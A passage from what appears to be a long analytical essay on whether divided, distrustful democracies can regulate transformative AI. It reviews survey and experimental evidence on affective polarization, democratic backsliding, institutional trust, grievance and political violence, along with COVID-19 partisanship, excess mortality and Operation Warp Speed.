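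Hauser and colleagues also tried to connect their result to actual countries. Across 128 of them, the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after the researchers allowed for income, inequality, corruption and several other differences. Democracy scores alone accounted for about 36% of the variation. This is suggestive, but democracies differ from dictatorships in more ways than anyone can allow for, and a national vote covers only one nation. The researchers expect uncertainty and inequality to reduce cooperation, and their players faced neither, since they all knew that the limit was 50 units and had the same right to 20.

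The game differs most from the real world in how the rule came about. The experimenters imposed the vote, and their software carried out the result. Nobody had to persuade the players who wanted 20 units to accept a system that would give them 10. A government could impose such a rule on rival companies if it wanted to and understood what it was regulating, but no one can impose one on rival states. Each state has to consent, and those that would gain most from staying outside have the least reason to join.

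## How divided, distrustful and resentful are societies now?

The third step of the pessimist's argument is that present societies are too divided, distrustful and resentful to carry out what they vote for. Software carried out the votes in the pool experiments, but in a country voters have to accept rules made by people they may dislike, and officials they may distrust have to enforce those rules. Anyone who thinks the whole system is rigged has little reason to cooperate with the rule-makers or the officials.

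Division, distrust and resentment don't always go together. Voters can detest the other party and still trust the courts, or get on well with each other while agreeing that the government is useless.

### Dislike of the other side

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of supporters of the other political side, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and its only rival 30 has a gap of 50. When there are several rivals, *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) averages their ratings, giving more weight to parties with more supporters.

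"Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization" combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies, covering about four decades. It measured how much more warmly people rated their own party than opposing parties on a 100-point scale. In the United States the average gap roughly doubled, from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. In six of the other countries it shrank.

| Country | Change in the gap, points per decade | Surveys |
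|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | 17 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | 6 |
| France | +2.6 | 6 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | 12 |
| Canada | +1.5 | 11 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | 10 |
| Japan | −0.3 | 6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | 10 |
| Britain | −1.1 | 9 |
| Norway | −1.5 | 10 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | 10 |
| Germany | −3.7 | 42 |

The Swiss figure comes from so few surveys that the true trend could be zero, and of the five smaller rises only Denmark's is statistically significant. Since 2000, however, polarization has trended upward everywhere except Britain and Germany, including in some countries where the long-run trend is flat or falling.

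The comparison also casts doubt on some popular explanations. People in all twelve countries went online, but polarization didn't rise faster where more people got their news online, and it was only weakly related to inequality. It rose most where politicians had moved apart and where the non-white share of the population had grown. With only twelve countries, these correlations can't establish a cause.

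*Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (Good Authority, 2025) reports that Americans who spoke to an interviewer gave the opposite party an average rating of 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Part of the long decline comes from changes in the survey. Interviewers used to ask about "Democrats" and "Republicans", but since the 1980s they have asked about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", which may make people think of politicians and activists. People also give ratings 6 to 8 points lower when they fill in the form themselves, as many now do. Neither change explains the fall from 31 to 26, because both figures come from interviews with the same wording. A rating of 26 is cold but not necessarily hatred, and Good Authority adds that cooler feelings are a reasonable response to parties whose programmes have moved apart.

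Researchers disagree about whether Americans are now unusually polarized or started low and caught up. Earlier comparisons placed the United States in the middle of the Western democracies. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) estimated affective polarization in 52 countries up to 2019 and placed the United States very high. One possible reason is that Mehlhaff's measure also counts how much each party's supporters agree among themselves, so a country scores higher when its camps become more uniform, even if they are no further apart. The same estimates show that polarization can fall. In Mexico it reached its lowest point around 2000, when voters united to remove the party that had ruled for decades, and rose again before the bitter election of 2006.

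A stable gap can also hide a change in how voters feel about the parties. Suppose voters once gave their own party 8 out of 10 and the others a neutral 5, and now give their own party 6.5 and the others 3.5. The gap is still 3 points, but it used to come entirely from liking their own party, and half of it now comes from disliking the others. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2025) found a change of this kind in data from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. Ratings of people's own party drifted down in eleven of the twelve countries, and ratings of other parties did so in nine. In recent elections in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States, dislike of other parties outweighed liking for one's own.

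In most of these countries, voters seem disappointed with parties in general, including the one they vote for. This is perhaps more manageable for AI policy than a division into two hostile camps, since disappointed voters may still accept a good rule from a party they don't much like.

### Weaker democracies and distrusted parliaments

Voters' feelings matter less if there are sound institutions between voters and political decisions. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg tracks these institutions by asking thousands of country experts to rate them. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers free elections, civil liberties, the rule of law and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

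By this measure, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. The size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy is 10% below its 2012 peak and back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it is 30% below its 2003 peak and back at its 1978 level. Weighted by economic size, it is 36% below its 2000 peak and lower than at any time in the past 50 years.

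Nord and colleagues favour weighting by population because democracy is meant to be rule by the people, but this makes the result depend on a few very populous countries. The share of humanity living in democracies fell from 50% in 2005 to 26% in 2025, and India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounts for most of that drop because V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy. V-Dem's best estimate is 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but some countries are close to the boundary, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The average weighted by economic size has fallen furthest, and it is arguably the most relevant here because a handful of rich countries are building transformative AI.

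The United States accounts for much of the latest fall. In 2025 it lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for elections barely changed, but its score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, to the lowest level in more than a century. Several leading AI developers are American, so a weaker Congress leaves more of the decisions about them to the president.

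These figures are experts' judgments, which gloomy news may influence. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at things anyone can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. The experts may have become more pessimistic without countries becoming less democratic. But a government can intimidate judges and newspapers for years before this affects who wins elections, and Little and Meng's data stop well before 2025. Their criticism is a good reason to doubt small changes in the global average, but a much weaker reason to doubt large changes in particular countries where the government's actions are on record.

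Political scientists pooled 3,377 national surveys, taken in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019 with 5.3 million respondents, to estimate how trust in institutions has changed in democracies since 1990. The share of people who trust parliament fell by about 8 percentage points, and the share who trust the government fell by about 7. Trust in the civil service rose by about 5 points and trust in the police by more than 12, while trust in the legal system barely changed overall.

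People have lost confidence mainly in the institutions they elect, not in public institutions generally. Trust in parliament declined in about 36 democracies, including the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and South Korea. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* lists only six where it rose: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of the countries had no clear trend. Trust in the legal system has also declined in many eastern European and Latin American countries and more recently, it appears, in the United States.

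The pooled data end before the pandemic. *A crisis of trust*, from the Australian Academy of the Humanities, summarizes a later survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In that survey, 44% of people had low or no trust in their national government, and 39% had high or moderately high trust.

Given this pattern, a technical AI regulator staffed by civil servants might start with more goodwill than the legislature that created it. But a public that trusts the police more and parliament less may also be slower to object when a leader uses the police against parliament. And as Onora O'Neill would point out, lower trust is a loss only if the institution deserved more. Among the former communist countries, trust in parliament rose only in non-democracies, such as Belarus and Russia, where parliament has done little to earn it.

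Social trust, the belief that most other people can be trusted, has also changed differently in different countries. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the share of people who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. In Denmark, the share rose from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009, according to Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen's *Danish Exceptionalism* (2014), which attributed much of the rise to better education and to state institutions that worked well and that people trusted. The Danish increase suggests that modern life does not inevitably make strangers suspicious of each other.

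### Grievance and its measurement

Resentment is the hardest of the three conditions to track. The most widely quoted figures come from the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual online survey in 28 countries. The 2025 edition defined grievance as a belief that government and business harm ordinary people and serve narrow interests while the wealthy benefit. Edelman's *Violence and Spread of Disinformation Now Seen as Legitimate Tools for Change* (2025) reported that six in ten people had a moderate or high sense of grievance.

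Resentful people were also more likely to believe that their political opponents' gains came at their own expense. Edelman found this belief among 53% of people with high grievance and 23% of those with low grievance, according to Cooley PubCo (2025), a law firm's blog. This matters for any bargain over AI, since people who hold this belief will suspect a rule simply because the other side likes it.

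Edelman (2026) surveyed nearly 34,000 people the following year and measured what it calls insularity. Seven in ten were unwilling or hesitant to trust someone who differed from them in values, background, sources of information or approach to social issues. The figure was 90% in Japan, 81% in Germany and 70% in the United States. Yet 64% of respondents said they trusted their fellow citizens. Many people evidently trust their compatriots in general but hesitate to trust some kinds of people among them, and the insularity figures are high partly because they count those who were only hesitant. Only 32% of respondents thought the next generation would be better off, and in France 6% did.

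Edelman, the world's largest public relations company, has an interest in what the survey finds. *Trust, truth and ‘organized lying’*, a critical study of the barometer, argues that the industry defines crises of trust so that business looks like the cure. The 2026 release fits that description well, since it names employers as the institution best placed to "broker trust" and Edelman sells advice to employers. China and the United Arab Emirates top the barometer's trust index, at 80 points each, and Japan and France are near the bottom. People living under autocracies may not feel safe criticizing their governments to a pollster. According to *How the World’s Biggest PR Firm Helps Legitimize Repressive Regimes*, some of the autocracies in the survey have also been Edelman's clients.

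The individual answers may still be accurate. A large survey can show that grievance is common, and the finding that it goes with zero-sum thinking is plausible. But the survey can't support Edelman's account of a world that has descended from fear to polarization, then to grievance and now to insularity. Edelman gave each edition a new theme, so the sequence partly reflects what it chose to ask about. Nobody has a series on grievance comparable to those on party feeling or trust in parliament, so we don't know whether people are more resentful now than in 1975 or 1935.

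In Edelman's surveys, the gap in trust between richer and poorer respondents grew from 6 points in 2012 to 15 in 2026. In the United States it is 29 points. If poorer people already think that institutions serve somebody else, they have less reason to believe assurances about a technology whose first profits go to its owners.

### How many people want to burn it down?

The more alarming claim is that resentment has made many people willing to support destruction. In its 2025 barometer, Edelman found that four in ten people would approve of at least one form of "hostile activism", which includes attacking people online, spreading disinformation, damaging property, and threatening or committing violence. The 40% isn't an estimate of support for violence, because it also counts people who approve only of nonviolent forms, such as insulting a politician on social media.

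Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux measured the wish to destroy in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023) by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground." People who scored high were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, largely regardless of which party the rumours damaged. The trait was most common among people who wanted status and felt society had denied it to them.

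In an earlier paper on Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, Arceneaux and colleagues (2021) found that some chaos-seekers wanted to tear institutions down to build better ones, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. The first group may be open to persuasion, since a reform that worked would give them what they want. The second resembles Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, though agreeing with a survey statement about burning society down is very different from trying to do it.

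Surveys are particularly unreliable for measuring rare and shocking opinions. If one respondent in ten clicks yes or no at random, careless answers will add about 5 percentage points of apparent support. This hardly matters for a view that half the population holds, but for a view that 3% hold, careless answers can outnumber the real supporters.

Earlier surveys had put Americans' support for political violence at between 8% and 40%. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) instead described specific attacks, such as a man driving his car into political opponents, and then checked whether respondents could recall basic details of the story. Those who couldn't were much more likely to call the attack justified. After the researchers corrected for inattention and vague questions, their median estimate was 2.9%, compared with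 18.5% in the earlier work. Nearly all respondents wanted the attacker charged with a crime.

The earlier researchers also had a point. People who approve of violence in general may reject it in a particular case, but their general approval could still make a violent movement feel welcome. Even 2.9% of American adults is more than seven million people. Hardly any of them will ever attack anyone, but assassins don't need many supporters. In 2025 gunmen killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and the activist Charlie Kirk. Low public support for violence is good evidence that a country isn't close to civil war, but it can't rule out attacks by individuals.

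### People think worse of each other than they should

Much of the case for pessimism rests on people's impressions of other people, which are often too negative. For *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert gathered decades of polls from about 60 countries, including the United States. They found that most people say morality is declining, and that Americans were already saying so in 1949.

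If those respondents had been right, people's reports of how others treated them should have got steadily worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this using questions about the present that pollsters had repeated over the years, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. The answers hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people hear mostly about strangers' bad behaviour and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present looks bad and the past looks better than it was. Consistent with this, people saw much less decline among those they knew personally.

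Standards may have slipped along with behaviour, so that what passes for respect today would have seemed rude in 1960. Experiments with money are less open to this objection, because the choices in them don't depend on anyone's idea of good manners. In *Did cooperation among strangers decline in the United States?*, Mingliang Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined the results of more than 500 studies from 1956 to 2017 in which people could help a group at some cost to themselves, and found that cooperation had risen slightly. Most participants were students, so the result doesn't cover everyone, but it is the opposite of what a moral decline would produce.

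The *World Happiness Report 2025*, by John Helliwell and colleagues, found a similar error about kindness. People around the world expected strangers to return a lost wallet only about half as often as the wallet experiments suggest they do. The comparison is rough, because the employees in those experiments may be more conscientious than passers-by, but the difference is large.

Partisans make worse mistakes about each other. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked Americans to estimate the makeup of each party. On average, they thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did, and 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were. People tend to overestimate small percentages of any kind, so bias against the other party explains only some of this. When Ahler and Sood gave people the true figures, those people saw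 the other party's supporters as less extreme.

People also overestimate how much the other side hates them. Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues (2020) found that Democrats and Republicans each thought their opponents disliked and dehumanized them about twice as much as those opponents reported. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that partisans overestimated their rivals' support for violence even more, putting it at several times the level those rivals expressed. Telling people the real level reduced their own support for violence, and some of the effect remained about a month later. Some of the hostility therefore seems to be a defensive response to exaggerated beliefs about the other side.

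These mistakes matter because many players in the last section's experiments were willing to hold back only if they expected others to do so. Someone who underestimates other people's decency will take more than they otherwise would, and neighbours who see this will wrongly conclude that people are greedy. People may also be getting fewer chances to find out that they are wrong. DiResta, in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, cites Edelman's finding that only 39% of people get news at least weekly from sources with a different political leaning, down 6 points from a year earlier.

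Still, some distrust may be justified. Most of this research concerns ordinary people, and it doesn't show whether voters underestimate their leaders. People may underestimate their neighbours' honesty and still be right to distrust their government.

### Can anyone reduce the hostility?

If false beliefs cause part of the hostility, correcting them should help. Jan Voelkel and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). They picked 25 online treatments, each taking eight minutes or less, from 252 ideas submitted by scholars and activists. They then randomly assigned about 32,000 American partisans to one of the treatments or to a control group.

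Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced dislike of the other party's supporters, the best by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. One of the most successful was a beer advertisement in which strangers with opposing views build a bar together, learn what they disagree about, and then choose to stay and talk. Treatments like this one, which introduced a likeable person from the other side, generally did best.

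The treatments did much less to reduce support for behaviour that threatens democracy. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring a court ruling to help one's own party, and only five reduced support for partisan violence. The treatments that worked on undemocratic practices tended to differ from those that made people like their opponents more. They corrected people's beliefs about how many of their opponents would break the rules, or showed what happens when a democracy collapses. Making people like each other more is therefore not a reliable way to increase their support for democratic rules, and it would be better to target that support directly.

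Much of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again about two weeks later, though some treatments still measurably reduced animosity. An eight-minute treatment would not be expected to undo the effects of a lifetime of political news, and repeated exposure might last longer. Nobody has yet shown that this would work across a whole country, where politicians and broadcasters who benefit from hostility would work against it.

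Nearly all of this research is American, which is a serious limitation because the American trend is so unusual. Lars Erik Berntzen of the University of Bergen, who helped run a 2026 experiment in nine democracies, warns that researchers have used the United States as a standard model for other countries and that this can be misleading.

### Which declines hold up

The best-established decline is in trust in parliaments and governments, which several methods of estimation show has fallen across many democracies. There is also good evidence that checks on executive power have weakened in a number of large countries, above all the United States, though global averages make this look more uniform than it is. The steep rise in partisan dislike is mainly American. Social trust has fallen in some countries but not others, with Denmark the clearest counterexample. The supposed moral decline of ordinary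 people is mostly a matter of perception. Grievance is widespread, but there is no long data series to show whether it has grown. The third step of the pessimist's argument is therefore much better supported as a claim about institutions than as a claim about the people who live under them.

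## Does division stop societies from dealing with shared dangers?

A country with a weak parliament and hostile voters may still handle a danger well, so the pessimist also has to explain how division leads to failure. Legislators may fail to agree on a law, or the next government may scrap it. People may judge the danger by their party's view of it and refuse to follow rules the other side made. Politicians may gain more from blaming their opponents than from solving the problem. The COVID-19 pandemic tested nearly every country in these ways at about the same time.

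### Deadlock and reversal

Polarization makes deadlock worse because legislators gather in opposing camps and dislike of the other camp hinders compromise, according to *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026). Rules that require more than a simple majority make it even harder to pass bills. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a determined minority, so the majority party usually needs some of its opponents' votes.

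The laws Congress passes still tend to get votes from both parties. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee, in *Non-Party Government*, examined every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that recent coalitions were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. They also identified 254 policy priorities that majority parties had pursued over about 30 years. The parties achieved only 10, or 4%, without support from the minority party, according to the University of Maryland. Curry and Lee also found that Congress passes about as much major legislation as it did decades ago (Library of Congress, 2020).

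But a steady flow of laws can still mean more deadlock. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes how the political scientist Sarah Binder measures deadlock. She takes the issues that people think need attention and calculates the share on which Congress passes no law. If Congress deals with 10 of 20 pressing issues in one decade and 10 of 40 in the next, it is as productive as before, but deadlock has risen from 50% to 75%. AI is adding issues to the list quickly. Curry and Lee's findings suggest that Congress can still act when both parties want it to, but that if only one party wants AI rules, it will probably not get them.

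Laws that pass may not last. In the mathematical model from *Does Ideological Polarization Lead to Policy Polarization?* (2025), rising ideological polarization at first brings the two parties' platforms closer together, then drives them apart. A change of power alters policy more when the platforms are further apart.

Vaccine policy shows how quickly a government can change course, even when the same leader returns to power. In 2020 the Trump administration spent billions of dollars on COVID-19 vaccines, including some that used new mRNA technology. In Trump's second term, his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. Madad called this a dangerous reversal in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*. Staff at the federal institute for infectious diseases were also told to remove language about pandemic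 preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

Courts can slow policy reversals. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports that a federal court blocked Kennedy's attempts to overhaul vaccine policy. Reversal is sometimes good, since the first rules for a new technology are likely to contain mistakes, but it is a bigger problem for safeguards that must work continuously for decades.

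### Party, belief and behaviour

During the pandemic, Americans' party affected what they believed about the virus and what they did about it. *The health costs of losing political representation* summarizes several studies of this. In one, researchers tracked 15 million smartphones and found less physical distancing in Republican counties, followed by more infections and deaths. In another, party was the most important predictor of whether people wore masks.

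Political leaders encouraged the split but could also narrow it. In the first months, the two parties' leaders gave conflicting messages. When their messages briefly converged around April 2020, voters' behaviour converged too, according to *Did COVID-19 change the political communication of polarizing leaders?*. The worsening outbreak may partly explain both changes, but many people were probably following politicians' lead.

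In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro played down the virus. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found that peaks in excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) were higher in municipalities that gave him a larger share of the vote. It is less clear that leaders benefit politically from denying a danger or blaming others for it, since Trump and Bolsonaro each narrowly lost the next election.

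The danger itself can also divide people. *Asymmetric affective polarization regarding COVID-19 vaccination in six European countries* (Filsinger and Freitag, 2024) reports a survey of 6,379 people in early 2022, which found that supporters and opponents of vaccination had become hostile to each other. A country whose political parties are on fairly friendly terms could therefore still split over AI.

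### Deaths in Ohio and Florida

Comparing COVID-19 death rates in Republican and Democratic areas can be misleading, because the areas differ in many other ways. The virus first hit internationally connected cities, which tend to vote Democratic. But between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, according to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*.

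Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, compared individuals instead. They matched 538,159 deaths in Ohio and Florida between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter records. They used pre-pandemic deaths to estimate how many people of each age, party and county would normally have died each week, then compared that estimate with the actual number of deaths.

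Before all adults could get a vaccine, Republicans and Democrats had about the same excess death rates. From April to December 2021, when all adults could get one, deaths were 25.8% above normal among Republicans and 18.1% above normal among Democrats. The gap was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated.

The timing is the best evidence that differences in vaccination contributed to the gap in death rates. If Republicans had been in worse health throughout, they should have died at higher rates in 2020 as well. But the more dangerous Delta variant also spread in 2021, and it may have been especially harmful to people with some other disadvantage more common among Republicans. Wallace and colleagues had no record of who had been vaccinated and couldn't adjust for individuals' illnesses, income or health insurance.

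The gap was also mostly in Ohio. In Florida it was small and generally not statistically significant, which would be odd if party alone explained the gap. Part of the reason may be that Florida voters register with a party, whereas the researchers classified Ohio voters by the party primary they had recently voted in. People who vote in primaries are probably more committed partisans.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an earlier version of the study by Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, put the Republicans' excess death rate after vaccines at 153% above the Democrats', compared with 43% in the later version. The gap changed much less, from 10.4 percentage points to 7.7. The earlier percentage was higher mostly because that version implied a Democratic excess of only about 7%.

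Some of the gap may have nothing to do with COVID-19. In *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, Elder and O'Brian (2026) used a survey that has followed the same Americans since they were teenagers in the 1990s. Between 2020 and 2022, when most of them were around 40, very conservative respondents were about 1.1 percentage points more likely than very liberal ones to die of internal causes such as cancer and heart disease. COVID-19 deaths didn't fully account for this difference. In a separate opinion survey, people on the right trusted their own doctors less and were less willing to seek care. These findings suggest that partisan attitudes to medicine now extend well beyond COVID-19 vaccination, though they don't prove that distrust caused any of the deaths.

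Even if party affiliation explains the whole gap in Ohio and Florida, it explains only a small part of the death toll. From March 2020 to the end of 2021, deaths were 20.5% above normal for the two parties together and 18.5% for Democrats alone. If Republicans had died at the Democrats' rate, about nine in ten of the excess deaths would still have happened. This calculation leaves out the harm that political conflict did to everyone, for example by delaying measures that would have protected both groups.

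Evidence from elsewhere is thin. In *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues (2025) searched for studies that had measured polarization directly and found only nine that qualified, all from the United States or Europe. Four linked wider political disagreement to less vaccination or less willingness to be vaccinated. Results for affective polarization were mixed. In one American study, people with a stronger dislike of their governor's party reported taking slightly more precautions. People who dislike the government may become more careful if they think it is doing too little.

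### Trust and infection in 177 countries

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They first adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions its government couldn't easily change, such as climate, altitude and income. Then they tested possible explanations for the remaining differences one at a time.

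Countries that experts had rated as well prepared for a pandemic did no better than others, but there were fewer infections in countries where people trusted each other and their government. Assuming that trust caused the difference, Bollyky and colleagues calculated that infections worldwide would have been 12.9% lower if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3% lower if every country had at least as much trust in other people.

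These large effects make sense, because people are more willing to stay at home if they expect their neighbours to do the same, like the players in the pool experiments who held back only if others would. More trusting countries also vaccinated more of their people, at least among the richer countries that had enough vaccine.

But Bollyky and colleagues state that they did not design the study behind the 40% figure to identify causes. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less inequality and corruption, and because the researchers tested each explanation separately, they couldn't tell which of these mattered. The infection rates are also estimates, because many infections went unrecorded. About 61% of the variation between countries remained unexplained, and trust made no detectable difference to the share of infected people who died.

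Trust can also help a virus spread, because people who trust each other mix more freely. In a comparison of countries described in *Covid-19*, infections peaked early where trust was either very low or very high. However, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports lower mortality where people were more trusting, so the benefits of trust seem to have outweighed the extra mixing in that country.

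Bollyky and colleagues measured trust rather than political division, and the two don't always go together. They found no significant link between infections and either populism or electoral democracy. Their results are therefore better evidence that distrust is harmful than that polarization is.

### A vaccine in a divided country

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress. Developing one for COVID-19 took less than a year. In 2020 the United States had an impeachment trial, mass protests and a bitterly disputed election, yet regulators authorized two vaccines before the year ended.

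Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the health and defense departments and private companies. By November 2020, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020), it was spending more than $10 billion on six possible vaccines so that one or two failures wouldn't end the whole effort. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies also saved time by overlapping stages of testing that they would usually carry out one after another.

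The United States can't take all the credit for the vaccines. In January 2020, the German company BioNTech began work on the first one that US regulators would authorize, and it later received €375 million from the German government. Pfizer, its American partner, said it had taken no Warp Speed money for development, according to the encyclopedia article *Operation Warp Speed*. Still, the American programme worked. It needed money, competent officials and a few companies with the right skills, but it didn't need Republicans and Democrats to get along.

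Vaccinating people, unlike developing the vaccine, required millions of individuals to agree. The country that helped produce a vaccine in record time then had trouble persuading its citizens to take it.

### When distrust protects people

More trust can do harm. Governments have an obvious reason to understate deaths, and people who believe false figures will take fewer precautions.

In *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) compared official COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, which are harder to hide. Autocracies appeared to have done better than democracies in the official figures, but that advantage disappeared when measured by excess deaths, and there was weak evidence that they had done worse. The most autocratic countries appeared to leave out 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic ones. Until August 2021,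 Belarus never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day. Turkey stopped publishing its total number of deaths.

Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go to one, so a gap between the two figures isn't proof of lying. Neumayer and Plümper adjusted for this as well as they could, and Belarus was the only country they said had clearly invented its figures. They argue that democracies were more honest because democracies usually have a free press and health agencies that collect data independently. These institutions are useful because officials might lie, and a public that always believed its government would have little reason to pay for them.

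This is O'Neill's case for well-placed mistrust, and it applies just as much to AI companies' claims about safety.

But distrust protects people only if it makes them check what they're told. Someone who refuses a vaccine because the other party recommends it hasn't checked anything, and has often just swapped one authority for another. Partisans are also much more eager to investigate their opponents than their own leaders. That can work tolerably well when each party exposes the other's abuses, but not when voters dismiss every accusation against their own side as a partisan attack.

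*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of public trust in governments that use AI. In the model, controversies change people's trust, people influence each other, and one controversy makes the next more likely. A shock fades if these effects are weak enough and grows if they are too strong, regardless of how much people trusted the system beforehand. A low-trust society can therefore be more stable than a high-trust one.

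This result is a useful warning against treating high trust as a sign of safety, but it largely follows from the model's linear equations. In any linear system, whether a disturbance grows depends on the strength of the feedback, not on the starting level. Lai and colleagues didn't test the model on data from any real society.

### Did united or authoritarian countries do better?

There is only weak evidence that governments that suppress open disagreement handled COVID-19 better, as they should have if disagreement were the main obstacle. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 countries in 2020 and found fewer excess deaths in the more democratic ones. The link was strongest for political culture, which includes how far people agree that democracy is the right system, so agreement about the rules may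 matter more than agreement about policy. However, only 10 of the 80 countries were authoritarian, partly because many such countries don't publish the necessary data.

China is the strongest case for authoritarian control. From January 2020 to December 2022, its Zero COVID policy combined mass testing, compulsory quarantine and regional lockdowns, and kept infections extremely low for most of that time. Then the government lifted the restrictions all at once, and about 90% of people in mainland China caught the virus in a single wave.

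Officials reported about 81,000 hospital deaths from that wave. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, reviewed four national estimates, which ranged from 710,000 to 1.87 million excess deaths. These estimates are all very uncertain because researchers had no access to official death records and had to rely on surveys, obituaries and internet searches for funeral terms.

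Even so, China may have fared better than the United States on deaths. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang and colleagues) estimates that China had about 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal under Zero COVID, and a net saving of about 767,000 lives once the final wave is included. The highest estimate for that wave, from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), works out to about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people. The United States recorded about 1.1 million COVID-19 deaths by May 2023, or more than 3 per 1,000. The Chinese figure covers excess deaths from all causes and the American one only recorded COVID-19 deaths, but the gap is too large to ignore.

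China's approach subjected people to nearly three years of severe restrictions that they had little power to challenge. The government also refused to authorize foreign mRNA vaccines for Chinese citizens, although China's own vaccines were less effective against the Omicron variant that caused the final wave. No opposition party could use that decision against it at an election. Authoritarian power wasn't necessary to keep deaths low, since Australia and New Zealand did so as democracies, though being islands helped somewhat.

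### Which kind of task is steering AI?

Steering AI looks more like developing a vaccine than getting people to take one. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator can inspect those companies without persuading millions of people to change their habits. Mass refusal, which did so much damage in the pandemic, is therefore a smaller threat to rules about how companies train and test AI.

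There are exceptions. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, its safe use depends on far more people. The public also has to decide which AI advice to believe and which videos are real, and workers have to put up with changes to their jobs. Low trust could do as much harm in these cases as it did with vaccines.

The comparison with Warp Speed is also less encouraging because the government was paying companies to do faster what they already wanted to do. Safety rules for AI would often require companies to slow down or give up profits. The vaccine programme is good evidence that a divided country can speed up a technology, which hardly anyone doubts in the case of AI, but it provides little evidence about whether such a country can hold one back.

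In governing transformative AI, deadlock and reversal are more serious problems than disobedience. A divided legislature may fail to pass a law for the handful of companies involved to follow, and those companies have less reason to invest in complying with a law if they expect the next government to repeal it. State governments can supply some of the missing rules, as a few in the United States have begun to do. Where no government does, companies can keep building AI while legislators argue.

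## What does the record with earlier dangerous technologies show?

Operation Warp Speed tested whether a divided country could act quickly, while nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals, biological weapons and fossil fuels tested whether people could show restraint. They did very well with the ozone layer and badly with fossil fuels. Human nature was the same in each case, so the differences must come mostly from what people had to do about each danger and how many of them had to do it.

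### Whose effort counts

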